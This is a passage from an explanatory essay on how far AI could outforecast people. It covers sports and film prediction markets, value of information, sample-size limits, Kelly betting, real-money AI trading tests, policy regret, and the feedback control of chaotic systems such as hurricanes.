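When Goel and colleagues used these methods to predict the difference between the two teams' final scores, the betting market's typical error was 13.3 points, about 3% smaller than the formula's 13.7. A poll of football enthusiasts had an error within 1% of the market's. In baseball, the market and the formula were equally accurate to two decimal places at predicting who would win.

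The result was similar for films. A formula based on the number of cinema screens and web searches predicted opening-weekend revenue with a typical error of 0.69 on a logarithmic scale. The market's error was 0.65, about 6% less. Goel and colleagues concluded that a few obvious facts provide nearly all the predictive power in these fields, and that prediction may be severely limited.

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, 2010), a short summary of the study, compares this to the 2008 Olympic 100 metres. Usain Bolt became famous for winning, but he finished only about a third of a second ahead of the last runner. Similarly, an AI could win every forecasting tournament while being barely more accurate than the people it beat.

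Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, has argued that AI forecasters may plateau because, once a simple formula has captured the predictable part of an event, most of the remaining uncertainty may be impossible to reduce with any amount of intelligence.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replied in August 2026 that sports are a poor guide because their organisers work to make them unpredictable. Leagues cap salaries and give weak teams first choice of new players, since few people would watch a contest with an obvious winner. Nobody evens the odds this way in world politics. The best team in a league may have only a 90% chance of beating the worst, but a forecaster can be more than 99% sure that the United States will not bomb Canada next month.

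Goel and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the football comparison using only games between a team with a winning record and a team with a losing one. The market's error was 13.2 points and the formula's was 13.5, so the market's lead stayed small even when the teams were unequal. But the league tries to equalise its teams, so even these games are much closer than many political questions.

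Alexander also argues that the market's gain is respectable, even though its percentage lead is small. A method that used only which team was playing at home had a typical error of 14.5 points. Adding the teams' records reduced this by 0.8 points, and using the market reduced it by another 0.4 points, half as much as the records did.

This argument works less well for films, which nobody designs to be unpredictable. Guessing the average takings for every film gave an error of 1.90. The screens-and-searches formula reduced this by 1.21, and the market reduced it by only another 0.04, about 3% of the formula's improvement. The market's error was therefore about 6% lower than the formula's. Alexander answers that 6% is a decent gain on a logarithmic scale, but the film results still support Reeves more than the football results do.

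People predict political questions much better than the football study might suggest. Alexander estimates that Metaculus Pros beat someone who always says 50% by 0.13 on the Brier score, while the football market beats that person by only 0.04. This shows that politics is easier to predict than football, at least on the questions Metaculus asks. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so the Pros score about 0.12. Nobody knows how much of that remaining error is unavoidable, so the comparison doesn't show that the Pros have much left to gain.

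Neither study measured the highest accuracy a forecaster could reach. A small gap between a market and a formula would be strong evidence of a limit only if traders had already found nearly every pattern that could improve the forecast. Traders have money at stake, but they might still all miss the same patterns, as people did when predicting text.

### Three guesses at the size of the lead

Alexander tried to estimate how well AI could forecast if its lead over people resembled some earlier advance. He used a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional forecasters score 35 and a perfect forecaster scores about 100. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally accurate forecasters, scores between 40 and 50.

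Alexander considers three comparisons, which he calls anchors. AI might improve on the best people by as much as prediction markets improve on simple formulas. It might beat Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats other professionals. Or its lead might be as large as the best chess programs' lead over the best human players. For this last anchor, Alexander rounds the programs' lead up to three pawns, about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He therefore triples the gap between Samotsvety and the other professionals.

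To show what these scores would mean, he considers an event that will happen but that the market gives a 50% chance, and asks what probability the AI would give it on average. The first three columns of the table contain his results. The other two convert these averages into forecasts that a calibrated AI might make on questions where the market's forecast is 50%, and show the Brier score it would get. The market would score 0.25 on these questions.

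| Anchor | AI's score | Average probability if the event happens | Equivalent forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets against formulas | 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety against professionals | 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% | 0.22 |
| Chess programs against people | 85 | 62% | 75% or 25% | 0.19 |

The differences between questions are larger than an average of 54% suggests. Suppose the AI can split the market's 50% questions into two equal groups, one in which 64% of the events happen and one in which 36% do. Among events that happen, 64% come from the likelier group, so the AI's average forecast for them is $0.64 \times 0.64 + 0.36 \times 0.36 \approx 54\%$. The AI has found real differences between questions that all had a market forecast of 50%, yet its Brier score is only 0.02 better than the market's. That is slightly more than the superforecasters' lead over the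 market on ForecastBench, where many of the questions were much easier.

The estimates are very rough. Alexander guessed some of the scores with quick calculations, partly with help from AI, and equal differences in score don't represent equal gains in accuracy. The top figure for Samotsvety comes from the team's own account of its record, which is also an advertisement. One reviewer suggested that 40 would be more realistic than 50.

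That choice alone changes the results a lot. If Samotsvety scores 50, it is 15 points ahead of the professionals, and adding another 15 gives the 65 in the table. If it scores 40, it is five points ahead, and the same reasoning gives an AI score of 45. For the chess anchor, tripling the five-point gap gives 55, about the same as the estimate from markets and formulas, instead of 85.

Progress in forecasting also need not match any of these earlier advances. Forecasters, unlike chess players, may lack facts that nobody could obtain. Other questions may depend mostly on facts that people have but don't understand well enough. Alexander suggests that one such question is whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, because a brilliant student of AI and economics might be able to work out the answer. Even then, a war or a new law could change the outcome.

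People also disagree about whether gains of this size would matter. Goel and colleagues doubt that a few percentage points would change many political or business decisions, because such decisions are infrequent and have other sources of error. Alexander would welcome the extra accuracy, because he has already ruled out 10% and 90% when he consults markets and wants to know whether the chance is 55% or 75%. As with the skiers, a better probability is useful only if it changes a decision. But even a slight edge can be worth a lot to someone who can bet on it thousands of times.

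## Gathering information and repeating small advantages

A forecaster can gain an advantage by reasoning better from known facts or by finding facts that others lack. Finding those facts takes time and money, and intelligence can reduce only part of that time and expense.

### What information is worth

The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. In the ski winters described earlier, a perfect forecast of the season's length is worth 0.6, the average amount it would save a skier who already follows the best rule. In general, suppose an agent will choose an action $a$ whose payoff $u(a,x)$ depends on an unknown fact $x$, and it can first see a signal $y$. The signal is worth

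$$\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,x)\mid y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,x)].$$

The expected value of a free signal is never negative for an ideal reasoner who acts alone, because the reasoner can ignore the signal and do what it would have done anyway.

Imperfect information can also be valuable. Suppose drilling a well costs 3 million, and one site in five has oil worth 10 million. Drilling at random loses an average of 1 million per site, so a company should not drill without more information. Suppose a survey comes out positive at 90% of the sites with oil and 20% of the dry ones. A company that drills only after a positive result will drill at 34% of sites and find oil at 18%, for an average profit of $0.18 \times 10 - 0.34 \times 3 = 0.78$ million per site surveyed, which is what the survey is worth.

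A cruder survey, positive at 60% of oil sites and 40% of dry ones, is worth nothing here. Even after a positive result, the chance of oil is only 27%, too low to justify drilling. A company that trusted the survey and drilled after each positive result would lose 0.12 million per site on average, so free information can hurt someone who overrates it. It can also hurt someone when others know they have it. If a car's owner has had the engine inspected and still wants to sell, buyers who know about the inspection may suspect that it found a fault.

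In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for everybody. The good survey is better than the crude one in this way because a company that has its results could imitate the crude survey by adding random errors to them. Blackwell proved that when one source can be used to imitate another like this, it is worth at least as much in every decision. When neither source can be used to imitate the other, which one is worth more depends on the decision.

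For example, one survey might detect all the oil but also be positive at half the dry sites, while another is never positive at a dry site but misses half the oil. If drilling costs 3 million, the survey that misses oil is worth more, 0.7 million against 0.2 million. If drilling costs 1 million, the company would drill every site if it had no survey. The survey that detects all the oil is then worth 0.4 million, because it rules out some dry sites, and the other is worth nothing.

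Analysis can't make the crude survey as informative as the good one, because nothing computed from a report can contain more information about the site than the report does. A superintelligence with only the crude survey would do no better at this site than a person who correctly ignored the survey, unless the superintelligence knew something else about the geology.

### How many trials it takes

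Suppose a treatment works for either 50% or 51% of patients, and an agent wants to find out which, with a 5% chance of error either way. After $n$ patients, the observed success rate has a standard deviation of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The agent should draw the line at 50.5%, half a percentage point from each possible rate. A bell curve has 5% of its area more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the agent needs

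$$1.645 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.005, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n \approx 27{,}000.$$

This calculation does not depend on how clever the agent is. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other way of judging the same results can make one kind of error rarer without making the other more common. A superintelligence that had to fix the number of patients in advance would therefore also need about 27,000.

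An agent can test fewer patients by checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the data support one rate 19 times as strongly as the other. This takes about 13,000 patients on average, and Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no method with the same error rates needs fewer on average. Human statisticians already use such methods, so they would give a superintelligence no lead.

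The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion, describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so that improving it is like making a ball rounder. His description fits this kind of test exactly. He adds that smart humans are not quite at the bound. Nobody has calculated the bound for most problems, as has been done for this one.

### What a smarter experimenter could change

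An agent can avoid needing 27,000 trials by running a different experiment. Suppose the treatment's effect is concentrated in patients with a certain gene, so that the possible success rates among them are 50% and 60%. Telling those rates apart takes only about 270 patients. Someone has to think of testing for the gene first, and a superintelligence might do so sooner than a person.

The agent might also find the answer in existing data. If hospitals have already given the treatment to 30,000 people, it may be able to answer the question from their records without a new trial, provided it can correct for differences between the patients who received the treatment and those who did not. It could also run many trials at once. If each trial takes a day, running 27,000 one after another would take 74 years, but running 900 at a time would take a month.

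In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes measuring the marginal returns to intelligence, much as economists measure the returns to labour or capital. A laboratory that is short of data may gain little from cleverer scientists, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots.

Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve. The outside world is slow; cells and animals, for example, grow at their own pace. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are inherently complex or chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than is possible today. Human laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people rule out some actions. Finally, the laws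 of physics make some things impossible.

Slow experiments limit how much an agent gains by thinking faster. Suppose a project needs ten month-long experiments in a row, and scientists spend another month planning each one. An agent that plans instantly would finish in 10 months instead of 20. It could finish sooner only if it needed fewer experiments or quicker ones.

Amodei expects intelligence to loosen many of these limits over time. An AI could invent a way to learn from cell cultures what researchers now learn from live animals, or help build a larger particle accelerator. He therefore imagines AI directing laboratory work as a senior biologist does, and rejects the view that it can only analyse the data people give it.

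Amodei, who leads a company that sells AI, estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells. He also estimates that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could be made ten times as often. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The delay suggests that people overlook uses for what they already know. It is weaker evidence about how much faster a superintelligence would have been, because researchers also learned a great deal about CRISPR during those years, and its importance is much easier to see in hindsight.

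Narayanan and Kapoor are more doubtful that AI can learn quickly where mistakes can cause serious harm. They point out that a program can master chess in hours by playing itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could collect driving experience only as fast as safety allowed. They expect the same problem with social knowledge, which may require experiments on people or institutions.

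The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. Self-driving software took decades to learn because it needed far more data than a person does, and future AI may need less data than people. The AI Futures Project adds that people differ enormously in how much they learn from the same experience. A sufficiently efficient learner might also discover a lot about society from the several hundred million conversations ChatGPT has each day.

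This is a good reply about driving, where one near miss can teach an obvious lesson. Teenagers do bring 16 years of experience with moving objects, but an AI can learn about those from other sources. The reply doesn't apply to the treatment that works for 50% or 51% of patients, because every learner needs the same minimum amount of data to tell those rates apart. Many questions about society are harder still, because a country can, for example, change its constitution only rarely and can't observe what would have happened otherwise.

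### Searching for eight dollars

AI has already made it much faster to gather published facts that take a long time to find and read. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes asking an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether a new project to end respiratory infections would halve the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. In five minutes, and for 8 dollars, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. At three minutes per source, a person would need more than ten hours just to read them.

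A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one reads the question. Nobody will know the outcome until 2040, so the trial shows that the search was cheap and its answer reasonable, but not that the answer was accurate. South Park Commons, an investor in Preseen, says the company's system draws on thousands of sources and has separate agents work from primary records, partly to keep them from making the same errors.

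Cheap searches make smaller decisions worth researching. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters for weeks would cost tens of thousands of dollars. If better information about a decision is worth 100 dollars, hiring them makes no sense, but buying an 8-dollar AI search does. An agent that researches a thousand such decisions gains up to 92,000 dollars over someone who researches none. However, people can buy the same searches, so the agent has this advantage only over people who don't use AI.

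More searching does not always lead to better decisions. In *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an interview published by The Transcript Desk, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, said that more than 80% of the work of forecasting is finding and reasoning about facts that forecasters can already check. But he said that spending more computation on a broad research question did not reliably improve the answer until early 2026, when models became good enough.

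### How an edge compounds

A small edge can produce very large gains if an agent can use it repeatedly and reinvest the winnings. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, calculated how fast those gains can grow. Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games while he can still bet on them at even odds. The wire is faulty, so each message is right only with probability $p$.

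A gambler who stakes everything each time has the highest average wealth but almost certainly ends up with nothing. With $p = 0.6$, the chance of surviving even ten such bets is 0.6%. Suppose instead that the gambler always stakes a fraction $f$ of current wealth. Each win multiplies wealth by $1+f$ and each loss by $1-f$. In the long run a share $p$ of the bets win, so the average number of doublings per bet is

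$$G = p\log_2(1+f) + (1-p)\log_2(1-f).$$

This is largest when $p/(1+f) = (1-p)/(1-f)$, which gives $f = 2p-1$. A gambler who is right 60% of the time should therefore stake 20%. Putting this value back into the formula gives

$$G = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The 1 is the entropy of an evenly matched game, in bits, and the other two terms subtract the entropy that remains after the message arrives. So $G$ is the information that each message carries about the result. Kelly proved more generally that, for any number of outcomes at fair odds, the maximum growth rate of the gambler's wealth equals the rate at which information arrives.

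The table compares two forecasters who bet at even odds, one right 55% of the time and the other 60%.

| | Right 55% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Best stake, as a share of wealth | 10% | 20% |
| Information per bet | 0.0072 bits | 0.0290 bits |
| Bets needed to double the money | 138 | 34 |
| Typical result of 1,000 bets, starting with 1 dollar | 150 dollars | 556 million dollars |

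If both forecasters bet one dollar each time, the better one would win 200 dollars on average over 1,000 bets and the other 100. Reinvesting the winnings turns this twofold lead into one of nearly four million to one. In an example from *The Kelly Criterion*, a web tutorial, someone who starts with 100 dollars and bets one dollar on each of 300 tosses of a coin with a 60% chance of heads expects to win 60 dollars. Betting 20% of current wealth on each toss instead would typically turn the same 100 dollars into about 42,000.

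Even after 1,000 bets, the 55% forecaster still has about a 6% chance of having lost money through bad luck. An overconfident forecaster who is right 55% of the time but believes it is 60% will stake 20% of their money on each bet and make nothing in the long run. Cautious gamblers bet less than the ideal amount given by Kelly's formula, because staking half of it keeps about three quarters of the growth.

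Kelly's result also shows how a small gap in accuracy can compound. If there are no fees and a bettor divides all their money between the outcomes in proportion to their own probabilities, their wealth grows at a rate equal to the market's log loss minus their own. If a superintelligence and a human both bet this way at the same prices, the difference in their growth rates equals the difference in their log losses. With a difference of only 0.01 bits per bet and equal starting amounts, the superintelligence will typically have 1,024 times as much money as the human after 1,000 bets. This ratio keeps growing with more bets, even if there is little room to improve on human accuracy in each one.

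If these conditions held, an AI forecaster that matched even the most cautious of Alexander's three guesses would be very profitable. An AI that correctly assigned probabilities of 64% or 36% to questions the market priced at 50% would beat the market's Brier score by only 0.02 on those questions, but it could double its money about every 17 bets.

### Contests that reward being slightly better

Small advantages also matter more when the winner takes most of the prize. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern disputes the idea that AI can't achieve much more than people because hard problems need steeply rising amounts of computation. Gwern argues that solving slightly harder problems than a rival can be enough. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and a delivery company that cuts its costs by 1% or 2% gains a great deal if its profit margin is only a few per cent.

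Gwern's main numerical example comes from chess. Ratings imply that the best program of 2016 would score 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If every game had a winner, the program would win 99.8% of five-game matches. A smaller advantage needs more games to become decisive. A player who wins 55% of games wins 59% of five-game matches, about 84% of 101-game matches and 99.9% of 1,001-game matches.

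Advantages can also multiply within a single project. Gwern suggests that scientific output may depend on the product of motivation, intelligence, creativity and other factors. If there are ten such factors, someone who is 10% better at each produces $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$ times as much.

Goel and colleagues made the opposite point with Usain Bolt, whose narrow lead won him an Olympic gold medal. Both points are right, but for different kinds of reward. Bolt's lead would hardly have mattered to someone who needed a message carried 100 metres. An army or a trading firm mainly needs to be better than its rivals, so a slightly superior AI could win most of what they compete for. A patient, however, needs a correct diagnosis and gains little from a doctor who is right 1% more often than other doctors.

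### What slows the growth

Kelly's gambler can always find another bet at the same odds, which real bettors can't. At the end of the 1,000 bets, the 60% forecaster would have to stake 111 million dollars on a single game. Buying on that scale raises the price, and once a contract that pays a dollar costs 60 cents, the forecaster can no longer expect a profit. For comparison, *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) reports that one broker's negotiated trades on Kalshi, an American prediction market, ranged from 25,000 to 7 million dollars.

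Trading fees reduce a forecaster's edge and can eliminate it. According to instructions for trading agents in *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), Kalshi charges anyone who accepts an existing offer a fee of 0.07 × price × (1 − price), with the price in dollars. On a 50-cent contract the fee is 1.75 cents, so the buyer must be right more than 51.75% of the time to profit. An agent that used 27,000 trials to establish a 51% chance could not profit from it on this contract. With this fee, the 55% forecaster needs about 327 bets to double the money instead of 138, and the 60% forecaster needs 50 instead of 34. The 60% forecaster's typical wealth after 1,000 bets falls from $556 million to about $930,000.

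Rivals also copy profitable methods, and their trades use up the opportunity, as with the Monday rise in share prices. Chernikova reports that institutions traded $26.3 billion on Kalshi in October 2026, up from $0.6 billion in April, and that the number of institutional accounts that had traded rose from 312 to 822. The investment firm AQR said it was exploring whether its models suited prediction markets.

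Kelly's calculation also assumes that the bets are independent. Suppose the 60% forecaster places five bets at once, each with a fifth of the money. If the bets are on unrelated events, the chance of losing everything is $0.4^5$, or about 1%. If all five depend on the same election, they amount to one bet, and the chance of losing everything is 40%. Similarly, if an AI bases a thousand forecasts on one mistaken view of the economy, many of them are likely to be wrong together.

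Finally, some decisions come only once. A government choosing whether to go to war can't spread its risk over a thousand similar wars. If a superintelligence had a 60% chance of choosing correctly and a human adviser had a 55% chance, the advantage would be five percentage points and would not compound. In a related case, Kelly argued that a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings should make the bet with the highest average return.

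### What AI forecasters have earned

The most striking reports of profit come from the founders of forecasting companies. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says Preseen's founder claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the overall market rises. Alexander believes both accounts, though neither comes with an independent audit.

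Kelly's formula shows that Preseen's claim is possible. Going from 35 dollars to 2 million takes almost 16 doublings, and someone who is right 60% of the time at even odds would typically need about 540 bets for that, or two or three a day for seven months. But people hear about such results partly because they are exceptional, and founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it. Another seven months of the same growth would turn the 2 million dollars into more than 100 billion, but Preseen's founder told Alexander that the feat could not be repeated, because the bot had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar AI were competing for the rest.

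In the interview with The Transcript Desk, Schwarz was more cautious about FutureSearch's own record. The company had made hundreds of trades on prediction markets, but its profits fluctuated too much for Schwarz to draw conclusions. This is expected from the sample-size formula, by which it takes about 1,080 even-odds bets to tell a forecaster who is right 55% of the time from one who is guessing, with a 5% chance of error either way. Schwarz said the share portfolio, published in August 2025, looked extremely good after ten months, but that this was evidence only about the forecasting methods of ten months earlier.

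Published tests with real money have gone worse. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading language models 10,000 dollars each to trade on the prediction market Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. Each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its money. The models also traded on Polymarket, another prediction market, where they lost an average of 1.1% over a shorter period. Models that did more research did no better. These were general-purpose models with simple tools, not specialised forecasters, and developers have since released much stronger models.

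A trader has to decide how much to stake as well as what is likely. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated what one set of an AI's forecasts about Polymarket contracts would have earned under different staking rules. Staking 10 dollars on every contract that looked underpriced lost 10.7%. Staking more where the AI disagreed more with the market lost 55.5%, because some of its largest disagreements were its worst mistakes. The only rule that made money returned 15.9%. It rejected doubtful forecasts, limited the total staked on any one event and staked a quarter of what Kelly's formula recommends.

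That profit was 131 dollars on 42 bets, so luck could easily explain it. The forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329, which is worse than always predicting 50%. The result shows how much staking rules can matter, but it is not good evidence that an AI can beat the market.

An AI can also profit without forecasting well. Schwarz said that most of the AI systems making money on Polymarket rely on other methods. Some offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, some exploit differences between prices for the same event, and some trade on news before others react. A superintelligence could be very fast, which would help with all of these, but such profits are not evidence that it can predict further ahead. Hedge funds with a forecasting edge would probably keep it secret, so public results may miss the best systems.

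Profits also depend on the other bettors. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) reports that most users compete against professional traders. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* describes an analysis which found that more than half of the accounts that bet on the 2026 elections lost money. The economist Eric Zitzewitz told Chernikova that some institutions specialise in trading against small bettors' habits, such as paying too much for long shots. A bot that does this can make a lot of money even if it forecasts less accurately than the best human forecasters.

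## Changing the world instead of predicting it

People with a practical problem can often change the situation, while bettors usually can't change the events they bet on. Suppose a farmer's crop is worth 100 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, and the two are equally likely. The farmer earns 50 a year on average. A perfect rain forecast would not raise that, because the farmer would still have no way to water the crop in a drought. An irrigation system that costs 20 a year to run raises the average to 80 without any forecast. A perfect forecast would then add another 10, because the farmer could switch the system off in wet years.

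Several readers made this point in reply to Heninger and Johnson's essay. One wrote that people with a cooperative superintelligence would ask it for plans that work without predicting unpredictable things, rather than for the predictions themselves. Another pointed out that humans already cope with weather partly by preparing for whatever comes. Headroom therefore depends on what an agent can do as well as on what it can foresee. An agent that forecast rain no better than a farmer could still outperform the farmer by inventing cheaper irrigation, though it might lose that advantage once the farmer bought the same system.

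### Actions that change later events

Hedge's guarantee assumes that an adversary fixes the losses in advance. Regret then compares the learner's loss with what another strategy would have lost on the same events. This comparison can be badly misleading when events respond to what the learner does.

Suppose someone decides each evening whether to complain about a neighbour's noise. If the person complains on the first evening, the neighbour takes offence and plays loud music every night for the next 999 nights, whatever the person does. Measured by ordinary regret, this person has done perfectly, because complaining and keeping quiet were equally useless on each later night.

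Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed *policy regret* as a better measure. It compares the agent's loss with what it would have lost by following another strategy from the start, including how events would have responded. Let $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the loss in round $t$ after the actions $x_1$ to $x_t$. If the comparison set contains the strategies that repeat one action $y$ throughout, the policy regret of an agent that plays $X_1, X_2, \dots$ is

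$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big] - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

Ordinary regret uses $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)$ in the second sum, which changes the latest action but keeps the history. Under the new measure, the person who complained has a regret of 999 nights.

Ordinary regret can make terrible behaviour look good. Arora and colleagues describe an agent that finds an action that always causes a loss in the next round, whatever the agent does then. If the agent keeps repeating this action, it loses almost every round but has hardly any regret, because any other action in the same round would have lost just as much.

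No learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. If a learner has two possible first actions, it must choose one of them with a probability of at least 50%, and an opponent can decide in advance to punish that action in every later round. The learner then expects to lose about half of all rounds. A superintelligence would face the same risk, because it would have no evidence beforehand of which action will be punished.

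Learning is possible if the opponent's response depends only on the learner's last few actions. The learner can then repeat each action for a block of rounds and learn from the block's average loss, since earlier actions affect only the first few rounds of each block. Longer blocks make each average more reliable but leave fewer blocks to learn from. In a bandit task of $T$ rounds, the best compromise is a block length of about $T^{1/3}$, and policy regret then grows roughly in proportion to $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, the blocks are about 100 rounds long and policy regret is on the order of 10,000, compared with about 1,000 for ordinary regret.

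People can use this method too, so a superintelligence would gain little where mistakes are easy to recover from and opponents forget them. Its lead could be much larger where one bad move has lasting effects, provided it could work out from other evidence how people would respond.

### Correcting errors before they grow

An agent that keeps acting can often control a system for far longer than it can predict the system's behavior. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees all winter without forecasting the weather. It uses *feedback*, repeatedly measuring the temperature and turning the heating on if the room is too cold or off if it is too warm.

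Balancing a metre-long pole on one hand is harder, because the pole is unstable. If the hand stays still, the pole's lean doubles about every 0.18 seconds. A lean of 0.1 degrees grows to 25 degrees in about 1.5 seconds, and starting a thousand times closer to vertical would delay that by less than two seconds.

Now suppose someone checks the pole ten times a second and each time moves their hand to bring the lean back to 0.1 degrees or less. The lean grows by a factor of only about 1.5 between checks, so it never exceeds about 0.15 degrees, however long the person keeps going. They only need to predict the pole's motion over the next tenth of a second. In general, if errors grow by a factor $a$ between corrections and each correction leaves an error of at most $e$, the error never exceeds $ae$. Without corrections, an initial error of $e$ grows to $a^n e$ after $n$ intervals.

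Errors grow while the controller reacts, so a faster controller has smaller errors to correct. In the 0.2 seconds a person typically takes to react, the lean of a metre-long pole roughly doubles, while that of a 15 cm pencil grows about sevenfold. A machine with fast sensors and motors would therefore outperform people by much more at balancing pencils than at balancing long poles. Some systems change too fast even for a machine to measure, calculate and push in time. For these, *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) gives formulas for calculating each push one or more cycles ahead.

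Skilled pinball players also use feedback. They catch the ball on a raised flipper and bring it to rest, which removes the errors that built up over earlier bounces, and then aim the next shot. The 12-bounce limit applies only to a ball that nobody touches, so a player who regains control every few bounces never reaches it.

### Holding a chaotic system in place

Chaos can reduce the effort needed to control a system, because a small push grows into a large effect. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) describes how to exploit this. A chaotic system never settles into a cycle by itself, but it keeps passing close to infinitely many cycles, called *periodic orbits*. They are all unstable, so the system soon drifts away from each one, much as a pencil balanced on its tip falls over.

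The simplest case is a cycle of one step. Suppose an insect population, as a fraction of the largest possible, changes from one generation to the next by the rule

$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1-x_n), \qquad r = 4.$$

The population's size jumps around chaotically, except that a population of exactly 0.75 stays at 0.75. If it differs from 0.75 by a small amount $\delta$, the difference doubles and changes sign in the next generation. If a keeper changes the growth rate $r$ by a small amount $\rho$, perhaps by adjusting the food supply, the next difference is about $-2\delta + 0.1875\rho$, which is zero if $\rho$ is about $10.7\,\delta$.

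For example, a population of 0.755 would fall to 0.740 in the next generation, twice as far from 0.75. If the keeper raises $r$ to 4.053 for that one generation, the population falls to 0.7497 instead. The next adjustment can be much smaller, and the keeper can hold the population near 0.75 indefinitely.

If the keeper can change $r$ by at most 0.053, this works only when the population is within 0.005 of 0.75. The keeper must wait for the population to enter that range, which takes a few hundred generations on average. Halving the maximum change in $r$ roughly doubles the wait.

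In Ott and colleagues' method, the controller doesn't need to know the system's equation. It records the system for a while, finds cycles that the system almost repeats, and picks the most useful one. It then measures how fast deviations from that cycle grow and how adjusting a control shifts the cycle. Random noise occasionally knocks the system away from the cycle, and the controller must then wait for it to return. If the noise is weak, the system stays near the cycle most of the time.

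Other physicists used the method on a real chaotic system in the same year and switched the system between two cycles at will. If the system had had a single stable cycle, small pushes would only have changed that cycle slightly. But the method can only hold a system near a cycle it already has.

### Steering the weather

The physicist Freeman Dyson credited John von Neumann with a sweeping version of this idea: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." According to Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes*, the wording is Dyson's, from his memory of a talk around 1950.

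Von Neumann was more careful in his own essay, *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955). He expected people to intervene in the weather and climate within a few decades, and thought they might weaken hurricanes. But he wrote that the main difficulty was predicting an intervention's effects in detail, so he did not treat control as a substitute for prediction.

In the first serious attempts to weaken hurricanes, American aircraft in Project Stormfury dropped silver iodide into storms from 1962 to 1981 to change how their clouds formed, but researchers could not confirm that this weakened the storms. Japan now has a research programme that aims to reduce heavy rainfall by 2050, according to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026).

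Researchers have recently looked for small pushes that chaos will amplify. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz’s butterfly attractor*, tried this on Lorenz's equations from 1963. The system traces a path with two wings, like a butterfly's, circling in one for a while before switching unpredictably to the other. They aimed to keep it in one wing.

The controller received only noisy measurements of the system's state at regular intervals, and used them to make three forecasts, each about four circuits long. If any forecast showed a switch, the controller pushed the system slightly at each step until the next measurement. It calculated the direction of the push by comparing a forecast that switched with one that did not. Pushes in random directions did not work.

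Miyoshi and Sun ran each version 40 times for more than 100 circuits. Pushes of 0.05 units, about a twentieth of the distance the uncontrolled system moves in one step, kept the system in the chosen wing in 39 of the 40 runs. Weaker pushes of 0.02 units succeeded in only two runs, and stronger pushes of 0.5 units succeeded in 21. Control lasted far longer than the period the forecasts covered, but the controller rarely succeeded with forecasts shorter than two and a half circuits.

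In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (2023), Sun, Miyoshi and Richard used similar pushes to prevent extreme events in a larger toy model. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) introduced a method that controlled the three-variable system more accurately and with smaller pushes.

In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to a detailed simulation of a tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, the controller made 100 one-hour forecasts and chose where to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air. The best places were about 250 km from the storm's centre. Removing vapour there weakened the thunderstorms around the eye, which release the heat that drives the winds.

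Sawada and colleagues tried six versions, limiting the interventions to a smaller area each time. The first five weakened the storm, but the sixth, with the smallest area, did not. The researchers suggest that the area treated at any one time could be under 1,000 square km, compared with the about 100,000 square km needed in an earlier study of ocean cooling.

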